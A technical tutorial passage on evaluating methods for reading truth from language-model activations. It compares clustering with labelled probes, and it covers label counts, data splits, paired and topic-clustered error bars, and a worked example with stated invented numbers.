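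Clustering followed by a few labels belongs on this plot as a method of its own. It clusters all the statements without labels, then uses the budget to choose the orientation. If the clustering's accuracy is $a$ in the right orientation, and the labels pick that orientation with probability $r$, the average accuracy is

$$ra + (1 - r)(1 - a)$$

With no labels, $r$ is one half, so the average is 50% no matter how good the clustering is. With one label, $r$ equals $a$, because the label gives the right orientation exactly when the clustering puts that statement in the correct group.

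In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, suppose the tester has 4,000 statements and splits them along the top principal component. The alternative is a difference-of-means probe that uses only the labelled statements:

| Labels | Unlabelled split, then orientation | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (either 76% or 24%) | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 51% |
| 8 | 72% | 53% |
| 50 | 76% | 57% |
| 4,000 | 76% | 83% |

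The probe starts to outperform the split at about 1,300 labels. A tester who compared them only on the full set of labels would recommend the probe even to someone with 50 labels, who would do much better with the split. Probes on real activations may need far fewer labels.

Eight labels are often enough to choose an orientation, but far too few to choose among many candidates. Suppose a tester uses them to pick one of 20 principal components, none of which is related to truth. About 77% of the time, at least one component will match seven or more of the eight labels in its better orientation. With 50 labels, the chance that any of the 20 matches at least 70% of them is only about 12%.

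Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, measured part of such a curve for detecting spam emails and dishonest answers. They fixed the probes' settings in advance because someone with only a few positive examples needs all of them for training. Which labels the tester counts also matters. For the five best probes, adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples to 1 to 10 positive ones raised AUROC by about 0.05 over training on equal numbers of each. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain was less than 0.01. Counting only positive examples is reasonable when negative ones take almost no work to collect, as with ordinary emails. But false statements have to be checked as carefully as true ones, so a curve for truth probes should count both.

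The number of unlabelled statements also affects the curve and should stay fixed. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on different numbers of pairs, it sometimes did well with just one pair, but results varied a lot between datasets.

### Splitting the data and choosing settings

Splitting the data by topic prevents a supervised probe from carrying details over from training pairs to test pairs on the same topic. Keeping the two statements of a pair together, as Vicidomini does, isn't enough if other pairs share their topic. Canavan and colleagues similarly split their sequences of computer commands, which came from 157 tasks, using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, with no task in both.

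The choice of settings needs a split of its own, inside the training data. This is nested selection:

1. Set aside some topics for testing.
2. Divide the remaining topics into groups. For each candidate setting, fit the method on all but one group and score it on the group left out, until every group has had a turn.
3. Keep the setting with the best average score and refit the method on all the remaining topics.
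4. Score the result on the test topics.
5. Repeat with other test topics until each topic has been in the test set once.

The tester uses labels for selection only in steps 2 and 3, so a lucky selection can't raise the test score. Step 5 lets the tester use every statement for testing without testing a method on its own training topics. A method presented as needing no labels has to use its own objective, such as the CCS loss, in step 2.

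### Seeds and intervals

The results of k-means and CCS depend on their random starts, so a single run can be misleading. Schouten and Bloem, for instance, trained CCS from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets. But repeated starts don't measure the uncertainty that comes from the sample of statements. Even if every run of k-means ends at the same split and gets the same score, a new sample would give a different score.

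Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, where one gets 50 right and the other gets 52. Even if each model would repeat its own answers every time, the second isn't reliably better, because each model's score would typically vary by about 5 from one set of questions to another.

An interval for the difference between two methods should make use of the fact that both answered the same test items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the difference on each item first. Let $d_i$ be 1 if only the probe is right on item $i$, −1 if only the clustering is right, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. The average $\bar{d}$ is the difference in accuracy, and its standard error is

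$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{var}(d_i)}{n}}$$

The standard error for a paired comparison, in which both methods are tested on the same items, is smaller than for two separate test sets if the methods tend to fail on the same items. Wang estimates that on a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison, but only 8 in a paired one.

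The formula assumes that the items are independent. If they come in topics, Miller adds up the deviations within each topic $c$ before squaring them:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

If a method does unusually well on a whole topic, its deviations there add up instead of cancelling, and the interval widens. In one case, Miller found that this correction raised the standard error of a single model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points on a reading test with several questions per passage. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that computes both paired and clustered intervals.

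The tester can check the whole procedure by comparing two things that don't really differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with two samples from the same model. The tester could similarly train two probes of the same kind, each on a random half of the training topics. If the procedure often finds a significant difference between such probes, the intervals are too narrow.

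### A worked comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether truth is the main division in a model's activations and, if it isn't, whether labels are needed to find it. The data are 1,200 pairs of opposite statements, with 30 pairs on each of 40 topics. The researcher records the activation at the full stop that ends each statement.

Before looking at any scores, the researcher makes these decisions:

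- All methods use layer 16 of 32, so nobody chooses a layer by its accuracy.
- In each of five rounds, the methods train on 32 topics and choose the true statement in each pair from the other 8.
- K-means keeps the best of 20 starts by its own objective. Logistic regression chooses its penalty by nested selection.
- Labels for 25 training pairs determine the orientation of each k-means split.
- A difference of less than 5 points is too small to matter.

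The results are:

| Labels for fitting | Raw activations | Topic means subtracted | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (k-means) | 52% | 81% | 88% |
| All (logistic regression) | 93% | 94% | 94% |

Random directions, oriented with the same 25 labels, average 58%. A classifier that uses only the wording scores 54%.

The probe scores far above both baselines on topics it never trained on, so it can tell true from false statements using the model's activations. But K-means on the raw activations does no better than guessing at this, and its clusters match whether a statement is about a person or a place, so truth isn't the main division in the activations.

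Logistic regression leads k-means by 41 points on raw activations but by 6 on differences within pairs. Most of the original gap therefore came from features more prominent than truth, which pairing removes without truth labels. Subtracting each topic's mean also removes most of the gap. Comparing k-means on raw activations with logistic regression on differences within pairs would have shown a 42-point gap, which a researcher might have attributed entirely to labels.

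To put an interval on the 6 points, the researcher counts the test pairs:

| | K-means right | K-means wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression right | 1,020 | 108 |
| Logistic regression wrong | 36 | 36 |

The difference is (108 − 36) / 1,200, or 6 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate test sets gives a standard error of 1.16 points, and the paired formula gives 0.98. But some topics are harder for k-means than others, and allowing for this raises the standard error to 1.9. The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 10 points. Labels help, but the interval includes values on both sides of the 5-point margin, so the researcher can't tell whether they help enough to matter. Adding topics would narrow the interval more than adding pairs on the same 40 topics.

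The researcher also plots accuracy against the number of labelled pairs, using differences within pairs. K-means followed by orientation averages 88% whether 8, 50 or all 960 training pairs are labelled, while logistic regression averages 74%, 86% and 94% respectively. A user with only a few labels should therefore cluster first.

All these methods might detect only whether the two things named in a statement belong together. To check, the researcher takes the directions learned from the pairs and applies them unchanged to 300 pairs of negated statements. Logistic regression scores 91% and k-means 86%, whereas a method that detected only association would score close to 0%.

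Truth can be read from the layer 16 representations of simple statements, including negated ones, but it is not the main way those representations divide. A user who can write pairs can find the true/false division with a handful of labels to show which side is true, though accuracy is roughly 2 to 10 points lower than with full labelling.

### What different results mean

The table assumes that the tester scored all the methods on the same held-out topics and chose orientations on other statements.

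| Result | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering fails on raw activations but works once topics are centred, and the probe works on both | Truth is readable, but topic is more prominent | Whether true statements are equally common in every topic |
| Clustering works only on pairs, and the probe works throughout | Features shared within pairs hide truth from clustering | Whether the user could write the pairs without knowing the answers |
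| Clustering fails with every preparation, but the probe works on new topics | Truth is readable with labels but not prominent | Whether more statements or more clusters help |
| Clustering with a few labels beats the probe, which wins with many labels | Truth is prominent, but the unlabelled direction is imperfect | How many labels the user can get |
| An unlabelled method does well, but random directions do equally well | The activations contain information about truth, but the method's training adds nothing | Whether the methods differ on harder statements |
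| The probe does no better than a classifier that uses only the wording | The dataset can't show whether the model represents truth | Transfer to statements where the word patterns don't help |
| The probe works only on its own dataset | The probe relies on something specific to that dataset | Whether a new probe works on the other datasets, and whether one trained on several kinds of statement works on a kind left out |
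| The probe scores far below chance on a new kind of statement | The probe tracks a feature that reverses there. As *The Truth Was Never Gone* notes, this alone doesn't show that truth was lost | A probe trained on both kinds of statement |
| A linear probe fails, but several clusters each contain mostly true or mostly false statements | Truth is present in a layout that no flat boundary can divide | A probe that can draw curved boundaries |
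| Everything scores near chance, with wide intervals | Nothing, because the test is too small | A larger test set, with more topics |
| Everything scores near chance, with narrow intervals, and the probe finds a planted signal | These methods can't read truth at this layer and token, beyond the size of signal they can detect | Other layers and tokens, and whether the model can answer the questions at all |
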